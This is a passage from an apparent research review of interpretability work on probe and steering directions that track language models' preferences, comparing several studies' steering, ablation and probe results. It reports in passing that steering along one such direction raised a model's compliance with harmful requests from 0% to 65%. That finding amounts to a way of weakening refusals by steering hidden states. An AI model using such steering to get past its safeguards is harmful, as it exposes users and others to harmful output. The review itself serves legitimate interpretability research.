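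The layer is probably the main reason for the difference. The earlier probe came from layer 31, while Gilg and colleagues steer at layer 23, where the effect was strongest in a sweep over 20 layers. The vectors were small, at most 6% of the average length of a hidden state. The exact endpoints are exploratory because the range was extended to 6% after the researchers looked at the results, and because some tasks appeared in both the calibration and the evaluation pairs. These two issues can hardly explain an effect this large.

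Steering also made Gemma choose harmless tasks while playing Kross, against the character's description, so the direction doesn't simply increase obedience to the persona prompt. It doesn't look like a plain refusal direction either. Steering along it raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, and steering the opposite way made Gemma refuse some harmless requests, but at the positive end Gemma also turned down some work as beneath it. Refitting the probe without the main collection of harmful requests gave a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.959 to the original, but that collection supplied only a tenth of the training tasks, so a high similarity was likely anyway.

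The direction might also mark a task as the one to mention next, whether or not the model prefers it. A reader of the earlier report raised a similar possibility. Asking the model which task it wants to avoid would help test this, because a direction that only makes a task more prominent should lead the model to name that task whether it is asked what it prefers or what it wants to avoid.

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, ran that test on a related direction, the difference between passages about positive states, such as contentment, and negative ones, such as dread. A model first described visits to two zones with meaningless names. The researchers then had it reprocess the same text, steered it only during the passages about one zone, and switched the steering off before it chose between them. Positive steering made five of the seven models more likely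 to choose that zone, although the text was identical in every condition. When the models were asked which zone to avoid, the effect reversed in all five. Gemma-3-27B, which Gilg and colleagues steered successfully, was one of the two models without a robust effect.

Gilg and colleagues face a harder problem with their second model, Qwen-3.5-122B. The probe predicted utilities better there than in Gemma, but steering moved choices by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. Much stronger vectors didn't help. The test used just ten pairs, and the researchers suggest that Qwen's design, which sends each token through only some of the network's parts, may weaken steering. The probe's weights may also make a poor steering vector. Probe weights did in the models Sadeghi and Becker studied, where the cosine similarity between the weights and the difference in means was only 0.25 to 0.46.

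Removing the direction from Gemma also had little effect on its choices. They matched the original ones in 98 to 99% of pairs, whereas removing a random direction lowered agreement to between 75 and 96%. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the choice depends on many other directions. Another possibility is that ordinary hidden states vary little along this direction, so removing it changes them little, while steering pushes them well outside their usual range.

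### Judging between two texts

Similar probes can recover a model's judgment of which text is better. In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied models that compare summaries, stories or chatbot answers. They put both texts in a prompt with a question, such as which is more coherent. They then made two copies of the prompt, called a contrast pair, one ending with a statement that the better text is Choice 1 and the other with a statement that it is Choice 2. They read the hidden state at the final digit of each copy.

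They subtracted the average of all the "1" states from each "1" state, and did the same for the "2" states. This removes the constant difference between the digits. Taking the difference within each pair then cancels most of the shared content. A supervised probe predicts the better choice as

P(Choice 1 is better) = σ(w · (h̃₁ − h̃₂))

where σ is the logistic function and h̃ a centered hidden state. An unsupervised version uses the direction along which these differences vary most. That direction has no natural sign, so it takes some outside information to tell which end means "better".

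The researchers also asked the models for a verdict in both orders and averaged the probabilities of the two answers. The unsupervised probes agreed with human judgments better than these verdicts did in all but one test, which involved the smallest model. On chatbot answers, both kinds of probe reached an F1 of about 0.8. Supervised probes usually did better on new examples from the same dataset, but they transferred less well. In Llama-3.1-70B, a supervised probe trained to order events in stories scored 0.58 on judging summaries, while the unsupervised one scored 0.76.

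Gilg and colleagues count a probe as successful when it agrees with the model's task choices, but Maiya and colleagues score probes against human labels, so a probe can only beat the model's verdict by disagreeing with it. Their probes show that the hidden states contain better information about quality than the verdicts express, which is useful for grading text but poor evidence of what the model prefers.

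Removing the probes' directions changed the verdicts' F1 score by at most 0.03. Maiya and colleagues suggest that many directions may carry the same information, or that the probes may read how the model assesses an answer already in the prompt, which may differ from how it produces an answer.

### Evaluation, prediction or description

The aim of the earlier report was to find an evaluative representation, an internal state that encodes "how much do I want this?" and helps drive choice. Gemma's steering results are the best evidence for one. The timing also fits, because steering works best in layers 17 to 26, before the layers where the choice seems to be stored. Copying in the hidden state at the end of the user's message from a prompt with the two tasks in the opposite order often flipped the choice, but mainly in layers 28 to 34. The model could therefore evaluate each task before it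 stores its choice. Gilg and colleagues do not claim that any of this involves experience.

A summary of task features explains a good part of the score, since a separate text model predicts utilities well and the score strongly follows the training persona's tastes. It can't explain all of it, because changing one sentence of a biography changes the score for the same task.

The remaining possibility is that the direction encodes a prediction of what the current character would choose. This accounts for the scores after the model is told "You hate cheese". Steering does little to rule it out, because if a model chooses by predicting what its character would do, changing the prediction also changes the choice. To separate prediction from evaluation, researchers would have to ask the model to predict someone else's choice while it is acting as itself.

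Berg and Kaiser steered models as they read about a person called Maya visiting the zones. This moved a model's own choice about as much as steering it during its own visits had, and the ratio of the two effects was between 0.99 and 1.08 in three models. The same steering also changed which zone the model expected Sam to choose, though Sam had visited neither. The steering seems to give the zone a property, something like "this is a good place", which the model uses for anyone's choice.

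Directions found from a model's choices or value judgments may partly encode general approval or agreement, which is broader than liking. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, had Qwen2.5-14B support or oppose 175 statements about values and found the direction along which its hidden states varied most. Projections onto this direction correlated at 0.995 with projections onto a separate direction for whether simple claims about alphabetical order were true. Steering along the first direction shifted choices between words like "correct" and "incorrect" but not between "apple" and "banana". Gilg and colleagues' probe, trained only on task choices, also separated true claims from false ones in Gemma by 1.9 standard deviations. The order reversed when the prompt described a compulsive liar.

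A direction may also begin as a description and become an evaluation during training. Berg and Kaiser compared versions of OLMo-2-32B from different stages of training. The direction for positive and negative states was already present in the base model and hardly changed afterward, but it had little effect on choice until the model learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Gemma's base model likewise predicts the chat model's utilities to some extent, and chat training improves the predictions most on subjects such as harmful requests, math and coding. Chat training may have turned a description into a preference, or the chat model may only collect more information about the task at the end of the user's message.
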